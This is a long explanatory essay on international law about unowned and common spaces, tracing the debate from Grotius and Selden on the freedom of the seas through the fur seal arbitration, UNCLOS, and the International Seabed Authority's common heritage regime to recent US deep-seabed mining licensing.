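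To establish native title, claimants still have to prove that their people have kept up their traditional laws and customs since before the British arrived. This is hardest for the groups that settlers drove off their land most thoroughly. In August 2026 a claim by the Gunditjmara people to part of the coast of Victoria failed for lack of proof of a continuing connection, as Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court rejects Gunditjmara native title claim over Victorian coastal area* (2026) reported. The Gunditjmara's ancestors managed the land intensively without ploughing it, and their ancient stone channels for trapping eels are now a World Heritage site.

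### Land that nobody claims today

Very little land now lacks a claimant. Bir Tawil, about 2,000 square kilometres of desert between Egypt and Sudan, lacks one because the British drew two conflicting lines. The border of 1899 follows a line of latitude and puts Bir Tawil in Sudan and the much more valuable Halaib Triangle, on the Red Sea, in Egypt. An administrative boundary of 1902 does the reverse. Egypt insists on the first line and Sudan on the second, so each country claims Halaib and says that Bir Tawil belongs to the other.

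In 2014 Jeremiah Heaton, from Virginia, planted a flag in Bir Tawil so that his daughter could be a princess. International law does not let a private person acquire sovereignty that way. Bir Tawil's status as terra nullius is also doubtful, since Egypt and Sudan each say it belongs to the other. Gold miners work there, and Ababda and Bishari herders have long used its wells and grazing land, to which they may have customary rights.

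The largest area of land that no state has formally claimed is the sector of Antarctica containing most of Marie Byrd Land. Antarctica has never had a native population. Seven states claim other parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. The United States and Russia recognise none of the seven claims, but each reserves the right to make its own.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the dispute without settling it. Under Article IV, no party gives up a claim by joining, and none has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does there can strengthen or weaken a claim. Running a research station on the ice for fifty years therefore does not help a state establish sovereignty, though under the ordinary law of occupation it would have been the state's best evidence.

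The freeze binds only the states that have joined, though these include all the claimants and every major power. A 1991 protocol also bans mining for any purpose except scientific research. From 2048 any of the treaty's voting members may call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban does not expire then. The parties could lift it only after agreeing on binding rules for deciding whether, and on what terms, anyone may mine.

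## Does the open sea belong to nobody or to everybody?

International law forbids territorial claims on the high seas, which make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean, whereas the Antarctic Treaty only freezes such claims. Lawyers usually trace this rule to *Mare Liberum*, which Grotius wrote for a trading company that wanted to sail in waters where Portugal forbade it to.

### The Portuguese claim and the Dutch company

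In 1603 a Dutch captain, Jacob van Heemskerck, captured a large Portuguese merchant ship, the *Santa Catarina*, off Singapore. Some members of the Dutch East India Company objected so strongly to the capture that they refused their part of the prize or sold their shares, according to the introduction to Grotius's *The freedom of the seas* (1916), an English translation of *Mare Liberum*. The directors asked Grotius, then in his early twenties, to write a defence of the company's campaign.

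Grotius wrote a long treatise but published only one chapter of it, anonymously, in 1609. Spain was then negotiating a truce with the Dutch and wanted them to give up the East Indies trade. Grotius addressed the chapter to the rulers and free nations of Christendom and, as Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas* points out, left out the capture of the *Santa Catarina*.

Portugal claimed the Indian Ocean and the Atlantic south of Morocco, and the right to keep foreigners from sailing there. Spain, which had the same king, claimed the Pacific and the Gulf of Mexico. Grotius examined the possible grounds for these claims one by one, including first discovery, grants from the pope and long use. According to *Acquiring Empire by Law*, most modern scholars think the papal grants could not create binding international law, though they did give a country more weight in treaty negotiations.

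### Grotius's two arguments

Grotius began by claiming that all property comes from occupation. A person occupies a movable thing by seizing it, and land by building on it or marking it off, for instance with a fence. A thing that nobody can occupy, or has yet occupied, therefore belongs to nobody. The ocean is too vast for anyone to seize or enclose, and the Portuguese had not even tried, relying instead on an imaginary line. If drawing a line were enough, Grotius wrote, the geometers would long ago have taken the earth and the astronomers the sky. Sailing somewhere first was not enough either, because a ship leaves behind it "no more legal right than it does a track".

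At most, this shows that nobody could own the ocean with the ships of 1609. Grotius's second argument was meant to show that nobody should ever own it. He held that anything that can serve one person and still be enough for everyone else must stay common forever. If a man lights his torch from his neighbour's, the neighbour's torch burns as brightly as before. Likewise, a Dutch ship sailing to Java leaves the water just as useful to the Portuguese, so they lose nothing they could fairly complain of.

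Grotius also answered those who still thought that Portugal owned the sea. He argued that even a landowner must let unarmed travellers cross his land if they do no harm, so an owner of the sea could not stop peaceful ships. He rejected the objection that the Portuguese had reopened the route at great cost and danger, replying that their first voyages had sometimes returned forty times the investment and that the Arabs, Persians and Indians had always known the waters off their own coasts.

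Grotius took much of his law from the Roman texts about fishermen and the shore. These dealt with quarrels between private persons, but he thought the same reasoning applied to nations, since each nation stands to humankind as a private person does to a nation. He also kept the Roman exceptions. A man could fence off a small inlet as a fish pond and own it while the fence stood, provided he did not hinder other people's use of the sea.

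### Why the label matters

Grotius noted that lawyers called the sea res nullius, res communis or public property interchangeably. He accepted the term res nullius if it meant only that the sea had no private owner. But he insisted that the sea differed from wild animals, fish and birds, which are also res nullius but can be acquired by anyone who seizes them. He wrote that humankind had agreed to exempt the sea from ownership forever because everyone could use it.

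If the open sea is a res nullius in the same way as a wild boar, a state with enough warships to control part of it can acquire that part, and states that arrive later have no grounds to object. If it is a res communis, the same warships can patrol it for a century without giving their state any title. Fishing crews own their catch on either view, so the distinction might affect them only if a navy excluded them from the area.

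Only Grotius's second argument firmly supports the label res communis, because the first would fail once a state could control the sea.

### Selden's reply

The English lawyer John Selden wrote his reply, *Mare Clausum* ("The Closed Sea"), to support the Crown's attempts to tax the Dutch herring fleet. Van Ittersum (2021), in *Debating the Free Sea in London, Paris, The Hague and Venice*, describes its slow route to publication. James I saw a version in 1619 and asked Selden to cut the chapter on the North Sea, which might have annoyed James's brother-in-law, the king of Denmark. Charles I later imprisoned Selden for his part in the parliamentary opposition, then released him. The book appeared in 1635, when Charles needed a legal justification for the fleet he was sending out.

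Selden accepted much of what Grotius said about how property arose but denied that the sea was an exception. His main evidence was that states had held seas. In *Of the dominion or ownership of the sea two books*, the 1652 English translation of his work, Selden emphasizes the example of Pompey, the general whom the Romans put in command of the Mediterranean to clear it of pirates. Pompey's command also covered the land within 400 furlongs of the coast. Selden argued that the Roman people, who had sent Pompey, were lords of this sea just as they were of their land, and he cited the Roman authors who called it "our sea".

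Grotius had already answered this argument in 1609, writing that the Romans policed the sea and punished pirates under a right that all free peoples had, not as owners. Selden's own example of Pompey's command supports Grotius. That command also covered the coast, but it did not make the Roman people the owners of every farm there, so it does not show that they owned the sea. It does show that a state can exercise authority over a large area of water, which is closer to sovereignty than to ownership.

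Grotius later came to accept, as van Ittersum notes, that a state could have jurisdiction over waters that its warships regularly patrolled or that its guns could reach from the shore. This brought him much closer to Selden than the titles of their books suggest, though he still did not think that a king could own the North Sea.

Selden also argued that use can deplete the sea. He compared waters that yield pearls and coral to mines and quarries, which hold less each time someone takes from them. William Welwood, a Scottish law professor, had complained in 1613 that Dutch boats were scattering the shoals of fish that once came close to Scotland's east coast.

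In 1636 Charles I's fleet made the Dutch herring boats buy fishing licences. Their own navy had not protected them well enough, so the crews paid rather than have their nets cut. Many people expected Grotius to answer Selden, but by then he was Sweden's ambassador in Paris, and Sweden claimed the Baltic. He also resented the Dutch authorities, who had imprisoned and later banished him. The Dutch authorities gave the task to his kinsman Dirk Graswinckel, who struggled to defend the free sea without offending Venice, which claimed the Adriatic and had honoured him for an earlier book. His reply was never printed.

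England maintained its claim after Parliament executed Charles I. The translator of the 1652 edition replaced Selden's dedication to the king with one to Parliament, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Mare clausum seu de dominio maris London 1635 by John Selden* (2024). Somos (2014), in *Varieties of secularisation in English and Dutch public and international law*, thinks that Selden's case for Britain became a model for Danish, Swedish, American and Prussian claims. Yet British and American naval power later enforced the freedom of the seas, according to the introduction to a 2016 selection from Grotius's *The Freedom of the Seas*.

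### Fish stocks and satellites

Grotius conceded the weak point in his second argument, which is that fish are "in a way" exhaustible. He said that even if a ruler could forbid fishing for that reason, the ruler could not forbid navigation, which uses nothing up. For a long time the concession seemed unimportant. As late as 1883 the biologist Thomas Huxley told an audience in London that probably all the great sea fisheries were inexhaustible.

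In the 1980s, trawlers from several countries fished for pollock in the "Donut Hole", a patch of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea. They caught about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 but only about 10,000 tonnes in 1992. The countries concerned suspended the fishery the following year, and it has never reopened. Each crew had been free to take the fish but could not save any for later, because a fish left in the water belonged to whoever caught it next.

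So Grotius's argument from plenty fails for fishing, though it still works fairly well for navigation. When there are too many boats for the fish available, somebody has to limit the catch, but a treaty can do that as well as a king who owns the sea, so the need for limits does not show that Selden was right about ownership.

Technology has weakened the first argument more. Satellites and radar can follow ships far from land, and coastal states now police waters up to 200 nautical miles out. Under UNCLOS, a state has sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. In its exclusive economic zone, which may reach 200 miles, it has the sole right to exploit the fish and other resources, but foreign ships may still sail through. The boundaries of these zones are imaginary lines of the kind Grotius ridiculed.

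States can also build in the sea on a far larger scale than the Romans could. China, for example, has turned reefs in the South China Sea into islands with runways. Under UNCLOS, however, an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own, so building one does not give the builder sovereignty over the surrounding water. The open sea now remains unowned because states have agreed on a rule against acquiring it, rather than because nobody can control it.

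### The fur seal arbitration

The first major legal test of whether a state could protect animals on the high seas concerned the northern fur seal. Most of the seals bred on the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. On land, an American company killed young males under a government lease. In the 1880s Canadian schooners began to hunt the seals at sea, where hunters could not easily tell the sexes apart. They killed many nursing mothers, whose pups then starved on the islands, and many of the seals they shot sank before the crews could reach them.

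American patrol ships began seizing the schooners in 1886, more than 60 miles from land. Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, protested, and the two governments sent the dispute to seven arbitrators in Paris.

The United States first relied on rights it said it had bought from Russia, which had tried in 1821 to close the waters within 100 miles of its coasts. It also claimed to own the seals. Because the herd returned to the islands every year, the American lawyers cited the old rule about bees that return to their hive. They added that the United States looked after the herd as a trustee for mankind. Britain answered that the seals were wild animals that anyone could take on the high seas.

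In August 1893 the tribunal ruled for Britain. Russia had given up its wide claim in treaties of the 1820s, so it had no such claim to sell to the United States. By five votes to two, the arbitrators held that the United States had no right of protection or property in seals outside the ordinary three-mile limit. The comparison with bees was doubtful, since a beekeeper provides the hive, whereas the seals had chosen the islands themselves. The United States later paid $473,151 in compensation for the seizures.

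The two governments had also asked the tribunal to write rules for protecting the seals if it decided that the United States could not do so alone. The arbitrators banned the killing of seals at any time within 60 miles of the Pribilofs, and from May to July across a much larger part of the North Pacific. At other times, sealers needed a licence and had to use sailing vessels and record the sex of each seal they took. The rules also banned nets and explosives, and banned firearms in the Bering Sea. Indigenous people who hunted from canoes in their traditional way were exempt.

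These rules bound only American and British subjects, so Japanese sealers could ignore them, and the herd went on shrinking. In 1911 the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia agreed to ban almost all sealing at sea. Canada and Japan gave up the hunt in return for a share of the skins taken on land. The herd recovered under this arrangement, after the United States had failed to save it by claiming to own the seals.

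### What the freedom of the high seas now permits

In 1817 the English judge William Scott, later Lord Stowell, held that a British ship could not seize a French slave ship off Africa in peacetime, because all nations had an equal right to "the uninterrupted use of the unappropriated parts of the ocean". The word "unappropriated" left open whether a state might appropriate more of the ocean later. Article 89 of UNCLOS rules this out for the high seas by providing that no state may validly subject any part of them to its sovereignty.

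Article 87 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists six freedoms that every state, including those without a coast, has on the high seas: navigation, overflight, laying cables and pipelines, building artificial islands, fishing and scientific research. The list is not exhaustive. In Hohfeld's terms, a state has a liberty to send its ships across the ocean, and other states have a duty not to interfere with them, since a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. The main exceptions are ships engaged in piracy or the slave trade and ships without a nationality, which a foreign warship may stop and board.

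States must use these freedoms with "due regard" for the interests of other states. A navy may hold a firing exercise on the high seas and warn ships to stay away, but it may not treat the area as its own or close it permanently. States must also protect the marine environment and require their captains to help people in danger at sea.

The freedom to fish has the most conditions. Article 116 lets states' nationals fish on the high seas, subject to the states' treaty obligations, the interests of coastal states and the duty to conserve the stocks. Articles 117 to 119 require states to control their own fishing crews, cooperate with other states and base catch limits on the best available scientific evidence.

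For salmon, UNCLOS partly accepts the kind of argument the United States lost in 1893. Under Article 66, the state in whose rivers the salmon spawn has the primary interest in and responsibility for them, and other states may generally not fish for them on the high seas. The state of origin therefore has something close to the right of protection that the tribunal refused to recognise for seals, though it does not own the salmon.

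Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. Regional fisheries organisations set many of the catch limits, but a shipowner can avoid their rules by registering his boat in a country that has not accepted or does not enforce them. A 1995 agreement on fish stocks partly prevents this. Countries that are party to it may let their boats fish in a regional organisation's waters only if those countries join the organisation or apply its rules, and they may inspect one another's boats there. States outside the agreement have not accepted these terms.

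Article 87 of UNCLOS does not list mining among the freedoms of the high seas, because the convention treats the minerals beneath them as the common heritage of mankind.

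## What does the common heritage of mankind add?

Under the common heritage of mankind, a company that wants to mine the ocean floor first needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, and it must pay over part of the proceeds for states to share. If mining were a freedom of the high seas, as fishing is, the company could mine without that contract and keep all the metal it collected. Diplomats took from 1967 to 1994 to settle the terms, and no company has yet mined commercially under them.

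### Pardo's warning

Pardo, the Maltese ambassador, put the problem to the General Assembly's political committee on 1 November 1967. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records the morning half of his speech. He described manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore lying loose on the ocean floor at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres. His figures came from a book by John Mero, who had studied the economics of mining them. Mero calculated that the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the world's 1960 rate of use, while known reserves on land would last 40 years. He thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100.

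Pardo argued that the existing law would give this wealth to the countries with the best machines. The ocean floor is land, and a state can acquire land by occupying it. The Eastern Greenland ruling had shown that international law requires little control over remote places, and the deep seabed is very remote. If the seabed was a res nullius, a state might gain a large area by working a small part of it.

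The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave coastal states another way to expand. It granted them rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if they could exploit the resources there. The limit therefore moved outwards as extraction technology improved. The Japanese lawyer Shigeru Oda concluded that all the submerged land in the world was already part of some state's continental shelf. Pardo pointed out that, on this reading, a state that governed a small island such as Guam or Clipperton would acquire a vast stretch of ocean floor.

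Some poor coastal states hoped to gain from such a division. Pardo called this hope an "utter illusion". He did not believe that a rich country would leave a valuable deposit alone just because it lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state that could not mine it.

Treating the seabed as a res communis would have prevented states from claiming territory, but a company could still have taken the nodules. A country without mining ships would have had the right to mine but not the means, and fewer nodules would have been left by the time it was ready. Grotius's argument that one person's use leaves enough for everyone else holds for shipping lanes but not for nodules. Pardo said that nodules were forming faster than the world was using several of their metals, but a single nodule grows by only a few millimetres in a million years, so a cleared patch of seabed will not recover on any timescale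 useful to miners.

Pardo was at least as worried about weapons. He expected the major powers to put missiles and tracking devices on the ocean floor and then keep other countries' ships away from them. He warned that this would lead to a larger scramble for territory than the nineteenth-century one in Africa and Asia.

In August 1967, the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations proposed a treaty in its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda*. The treaty would forbid national appropriation of the seabed and create an agency to control all activity there "as a trustee for all countries". The net proceeds would go mainly to the development of poor countries.

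Pardo did not want the United Nations itself to run the seabed, because he doubted that countries able to mine the ocean floor would accept a body in which a superpower's vote counted for no more than a small country's (quoted in Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*). The later negotiations showed that he was right.

Both the phrase and the proposed agency predated Pardo. In 1958 Prince Waithayakon of Thailand, who presided over a UN conference on the law of the sea, called the sea the common heritage of mankind. In 1966 a private American commission proposed a UN agency to own marine resources and lease them out. Pardo's contribution was to bring the idea before the General Assembly as a government's formal proposal. His economic forecast was less sound. Within four months the UN Secretary-General reported that most people in the business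 considered the nodules' commercial prospects highly uncertain, perhaps for decades.

### From a declaration to a treaty

The General Assembly set up a committee to study the question. In 1969 many of its members said that the concepts of res nullius and res communis "were of little practical value" for the seabed. Others replied that the common heritage of mankind had no legal content.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2749, the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor*, on 17 December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It applies the status of common heritage of mankind to both the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources. No state or person may appropriate the area, and states must share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. The declaration does not change the legal status of the water above,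 so ships kept their freedom to sail there.

The declaration placed all mining under an international regime "to be established", and despite the large majority in favour, states disagreed about what companies could do in the meantime. Developing countries concluded that nobody could mine until the regime existed, while the United States held that mining was still a lawful use of the high seas. A 1969 Assembly resolution for an explicit halt to exploitation had passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most industrialised states had opposed it.

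Rich countries did not reject the principle itself. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that all nations give up their claims to the seabed beyond a depth of 200 metres, regard its resources as the common heritage of mankind, and spend substantial royalties on international purposes, particularly aid to developing countries. The main dispute was over who would do the mining. Industrialised states wanted an authority that would license companies and have little discretion to refuse them. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, wanted the authority itself to do the mining through its own company, the Enterprise.

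### What UNCLOS says

The negotiators put the result into Part XI of UNCLOS. Its main principles are in Articles 136 to 149, which the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* reproduces. "The Area" is the treaty's name for the seabed and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction, which make up about half the ocean floor.

| Element | Article | Does the open sea, a res communis, have it too? |
|---|---|---|
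| No state or person may appropriate any part of the Area | 137 | Yes, no state may validly claim the high seas |
| All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole | 137 | No, a fish belongs to nobody until someone catches it |
| An authority acts on mankind's behalf | 137 | No, ships need no common manager's permission |
| States share the financial benefits equitably | 140 | No, the crew keeps its catch |
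| Only peaceful use | 141 | Yes, under Article 88 |
| The authority makes rules to protect the environment | 145 | Only in part, since states have duties to protect the sea but no single body makes the rules |

The most important addition is that the minerals, unlike fish, have a beneficiary before anyone takes them. Article 137 vests all rights in the Area's resources in mankind as a whole. Mankind cannot sign a contract or go to court, so the Authority acts for it, much as a trustee manages property for children.

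States and companies cannot come to own a nodule just by picking it up, which in Hohfeld's terms is a disability. The parties to UNCLOS may not recognise any claim to the nodule that arises outside Part XI. The Authority can lift the disability by contract. Under an annex to the treaty, a miner who has followed the rules gets title to the minerals on recovery and can then sell the metal. But under Article 137, even the Authority cannot sell a deposit while it is still in the seabed.

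The requirement of peaceful use restricted military activity less than Pardo had hoped. Most states understand it to allow military activities that comply with the UN Charter. A separate treaty, opened for signature in 1971, bans nuclear weapons from the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast.

Every company also needs a state to sponsor it. Under Article 139, that state must make sure the company obeys the rules and may have to pay for damage if it fails to do so. The state is not liable for the company's misconduct if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent it.

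The term "resources" in Part XI covers minerals, not the animals and microbes that live among them. Article 149 deals separately with archaeological and historical objects. States must preserve or dispose of these objects for the benefit of mankind, with particular regard to the preferential rights of the country of origin, so a galleon found in the Area does not simply go to its finder. The article does not name anyone to decide how this rule applies to a particular wreck.

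### One site for the miner and one for the Authority

In April 1976, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, offered a compromise between licensing companies and leaving all the mining to the Enterprise. Each company would propose two mine sites. The Authority would take one for itself or for developing countries, and the company would mine the other. UNCLOS adopted this system in Annex III.

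Suppose a company surveys part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich region between Hawaii and Mexico. It estimates that the nodules are worth $10 billion and divides the area into two parts with $5 billion of nodules in each. It gives the Authority all its data on both parts. The Authority reserves the western part, and the company gets a contract for the eastern part. The Enterprise or a developing country can later apply for the western part without having paid for the first survey.

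The procedure is like having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. If the company left $7 billion on one side and $3 billion on the other, the Authority could reserve the better side. But unlike the child who chooses, the Authority knows little beyond what the company's survey shows. A company that suspected its instruments had missed a rich patch could draw the line to suit itself, though it would still run some risk of losing the patch.

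Foreign investors can also benefit from the reserved sites. Nauru Ocean Resources, the subsidiary of The Metals Company that sued the Authority in June 2026, holds an exploration contract for reserved areas because Nauru, a developing state, sponsors it. Nauru has about 12,000 people and could not pay for a mining ship, so a foreign partner may be its only way to use the reserved areas. But it is doubtful whether a developing country is really taking part in mining if it sponsors a Canadian-owned company in return for payment.

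The Authority later relaxed the system for two other kinds of deposit, metal sulphides around hot springs and cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains. Applicants for these deposits may offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture instead of a second site.

### What a royalty might bring in

Under the 1982 text, a miner who chose to pay only a production charge would owe 5 per cent of the metal's market value for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. The 1994 Agreement dropped these figures and required the Authority to set rates within the range that miners pay on land for similar minerals.

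In 2019 a working group of the Authority's Council discussed a royalty of 2 per cent in the early years of a mine, rising to 6 per cent. At those rates, a mine that produces metal worth $1 billion a year would pay $20 million a year at first and $60 million a year later.

- At 2 per cent it would pay $20 million a year. Divided equally among the Authority's roughly 170 members, that is about $118,000 each.
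- At 6 per cent it would pay $60 million, or about $353,000 for each member. Spread over everyone on earth, it comes to less than one US cent per person.
- At the old 12 per cent it would pay $120 million, or about $706,000 for each member.

These sums leave out the Authority's running costs, which would be deducted first. They are also based on equal shares, although Article 140 calls for equitable ones, which could mean more for poor countries. Ten such mines paying 6 per cent would bring in $600 million a year. That would matter to Nauru, but it would do little to fulfil the Group of 77's hope of closing the gap between rich and poor nations. African states objected that the proposed rates were too low for irreplaceable minerals.

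### What Reagan objected to

President Reagan ordered a review of the draft treaty in 1981, when the negotiations were almost finished. Nandan and colleagues list the American objections to the mining rules. Companies would have had to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing states. States would have had to help finance the Enterprise, which would then compete with their own companies on favourable terms. The treaty limited nodule mining to protect producers on land. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council, and a later review conference could adopt amendments that bound it without its consent.

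The objection to amendments was strong, because states do not normally accept new treaty obligations that they have refused to ratify. The production limit was also hard to justify as a benefit to mankind. It would have tied output to growth in world nickel consumption, helping countries that exported the metals, including Canada as well as much poorer ones, by keeping prices up for everyone who bought them. The objection to sharing revenue was much more fundamental, since without some payment the common heritage would have been little more than a licensing system.

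In 1982 the American delegation submitted 68 pages of proposed amendments. The Group of 77 refused to negotiate on them. A group of mostly small and medium-sized Western states drafted a compromise, but the head of the American delegation would not consider it. On 30 April the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it.

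### The bargain of 1994

By 1989, 42 states had ratified UNCLOS, all except Iceland developing countries. Together they paid only 4 per cent of the UN budget, so they could hardly have afforded the Authority, let alone a mining company. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped. The Soviet bloc was breaking up, and many governments had lost faith in state-run industry. From 1990 the UN Secretary-General held informal talks between the two sides, which led to an agreement on the implementation of Part XI in July 1994. The agreement prevails where it conflicts with the original text.

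The agreement ended the compulsory transfer of technology. The Enterprise and developing states now have to buy what they need on the open market or get it through joint ventures. If they cannot, the Authority may ask mining companies and their sponsoring states to help them obtain it on fair commercial terms.

It also abolished the production limit and ruled out subsidies for seabed mining. The Authority is to use part of its income to help developing countries whose mineral exports suffer, instead of keeping prices up for producers on land. States no longer have to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and the Enterprise must begin with joint ventures.

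The change to voting was less obvious. The Council has 36 members. Four represent the largest consumers of the metals, four the largest investors in seabed mining and four the main exporters. Each of these groups forms a "chamber", and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, but a majority in any one chamber can block the decision. Three large consumers can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. The consumers' group includes a seat for the United States if it ever joins.

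The rule for approving contracts favours the applicant even more. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber, so two members of a four-member chamber can block a rejection.

Germany joined UNCLOS in 1994 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

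### Did the bargain empty the idea?

Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who had chaired the working group on the mining system in the 1970s, published an essay on the common heritage of mankind in 1996 with the subtitle "From Metaphor to Myth". The Indian lawyer R. P. Anand wrote of the "mutilation of an ideal". To such critics, the common heritage was meant to give developing countries a part in running and mining the seabed, as well as a payment. After 1994 developing countries had only a share in royalties that might never be paid, with no right to the technology, no publicly funded Enterprise and no way to outvote the industrialised states.

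Nandan and colleagues take the opposite view and call the abandoned rules "troublesome". Nandan had a stake, since he chaired the group that negotiated the agreement and later became the Authority's Secretary-General. But he and his co-authors have a good point about participation, because a treaty that bound only states without the money or technology to mine would have done very little for mankind.

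The critics are right that developing countries lost much of their control, but they are less convincing when they suggest that nothing is left of the principle. The agreement did not change Articles 136, 137 or 140, so the minerals still belong to no state or company, and the duty to share the benefits remains. Likewise, a landowner who lets a company dig gravel in return for a royalty still owns the land. The original plan might also have cost developing countries money, because a mine built by states for the Enterprise in the 1980s, when private investors were leaving the business, would probably have made a loss.

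Pardo was disappointed for a different reason. While diplomats argued about nodules, coastal states gained exclusive rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and in places farther. Nearly all known offshore oil and gas lies within those limits. The common heritage therefore covers a very large area but excludes most of the resources that companies already knew how to extract at a profit.

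### What the Authority has produced

The Authority is based in Kingston, Jamaica. All its members sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy, while the Council approves contracts and drafts the rules with the help of its Legal and Technical Commission. The Enterprise exists in law but has never mined anything.

The Authority signed its first exploration contracts in 2001 and now has about thirty. Most are for nodules, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. A contract lasts 15 years, with possible extensions, and gives its holder the exclusive right to explore an area for a particular kind of mineral. It does not allow commercial mining, but its holder has priority over other applicants if the Authority later opens the area to mining.

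The rules for exploration were complete by 2012, but those for mining are still unfinished. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the rules within two years. Nauru did this in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in July 2023. If an application arrives before the rules are ready, the Council must still consider it, and members disagree about whether they could refuse it. The Council met from 13 to 24 July 2026 and put off the rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. By then the United States was preparing to license mining on its own, and the first lawsuits against the Authority had reached the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

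The delay is partly deliberate. More than 35 states want a moratorium or at least a pause, because mining machines would remove the nodules that many animals live on, and the sediment they stir up could spread well beyond the mine. These states can cite Article 145, which requires effective protection of the marine environment. Governments that sponsor mining companies answer that the Authority's task is also to develop the minerals, and that mankind receives no income from them until they are mined.

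To protect the seabed, the Authority has closed 13 large areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone to mining, nearly two million square kilometres in all. Exploration companies must train people from developing countries and pay fees that help to cover the Authority's costs. The Authority publishes the environmental data the companies collect. There have been no mining royalties to share yet, and the members have not agreed on how to divide them. The Authority's Finance Committee has considered putting the money into a common fund instead of paying each government a small sum.

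## Can a state outside the seabed treaty take the minerals anyway?

The United States has never joined UNCLOS, and a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. The US government therefore holds that an American company may mine the deep seabed with an American permit and no contract from the Authority. That position may be wrong if the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary international law, which can bind a state that has not joined the treaty. Custom consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

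### The American law of 1980

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a stopgap until the UNCLOS negotiators agreed on a treaty. One of the Act's stated purposes, quoted in *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* (Lathrop, 2026), was to encourage a treaty that would give "legal definition" to the principle that the minerals are the common heritage of mankind. The United States then voted against the treaty and kept the Act.

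The Act treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. It disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed and ownership of its minerals. An American company needs permission only because the United States may regulate its own citizens wherever they work. The Environmental Law Institute's *DSHMRA 101* (2026) describes the two forms of permission that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) grants. An exploration licence lasts 10 years and lets a company survey the seabed and take the small amounts of ore it needs to test its equipment. A commercial recovery permit lasts 20 years and lets the company mine for profit. Before granting either, NOAA must assess the environmental effects and make written findings on matters including the freedom of the high seas and the international obligations of the United States.

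A permit holder may own and sell the nodules it recovers. The Act therefore treats the seabed as a res communis and the nodules much like fish, which belong to whoever catches them. But a miner must first get a permit, and NOAA ranks competing applicants by who filed first.

A US licence excludes other Americans and companies from states that have reciprocal arrangements with the United States, but nobody else. A Chinese ship that arrived at the same site would be using the same freedom. In Hohfeld's terms, the American company has a liberty to mine but no right to keep foreign rivals off the deposit. NOAA acknowledged this in a 2017 notice, warning that a company's domestic rights "are not secured internationally" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, 2026). A contract with the Authority is exclusive, at least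 against companies from the treaty's members, which is a considerable advantage for anyone trying to raise money for a mine.

### What NOAA has approved so far

NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. Two remain in force, both held by the defence company Lockheed Martin, and no holder has mined commercially. Executive Order 14285, of 24 April 2025, required NOAA to speed up its reviews. The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, filed its first applications five days later. On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for a licence and a permit together, and TMC USA did so the next day.

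In May 2026 NOAA certified a separate TMC USA application for exploration only. The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA withheld studies of the environmental effects and information on whether the company qualified for a licence, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The lawsuit concerns the procedure for that one application, so it would not settle whether the United States may license mining at all.

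Certification is an intermediate step. In August NOAA was still planning the environmental impact statement for the application it had certified in May. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, updated on 2 July 2026, lists Lockheed Martin's two exploration licences and no commercial recovery permits. The Congressional Research Service found that there were still none on 18 November, so no company had a permit when Mathlouthi wrote that such licensing had begun. The Metals Company expects a decision on its combined application by mid-December, which could result in the first commercial recovery permit.

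Four other companies have applications that NOAA considers complete. Two of them, American Metal Resources and its subsidiary SeaX, want seabed that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries. American Metal Resources also wants part of an area that another American applicant has asked for.

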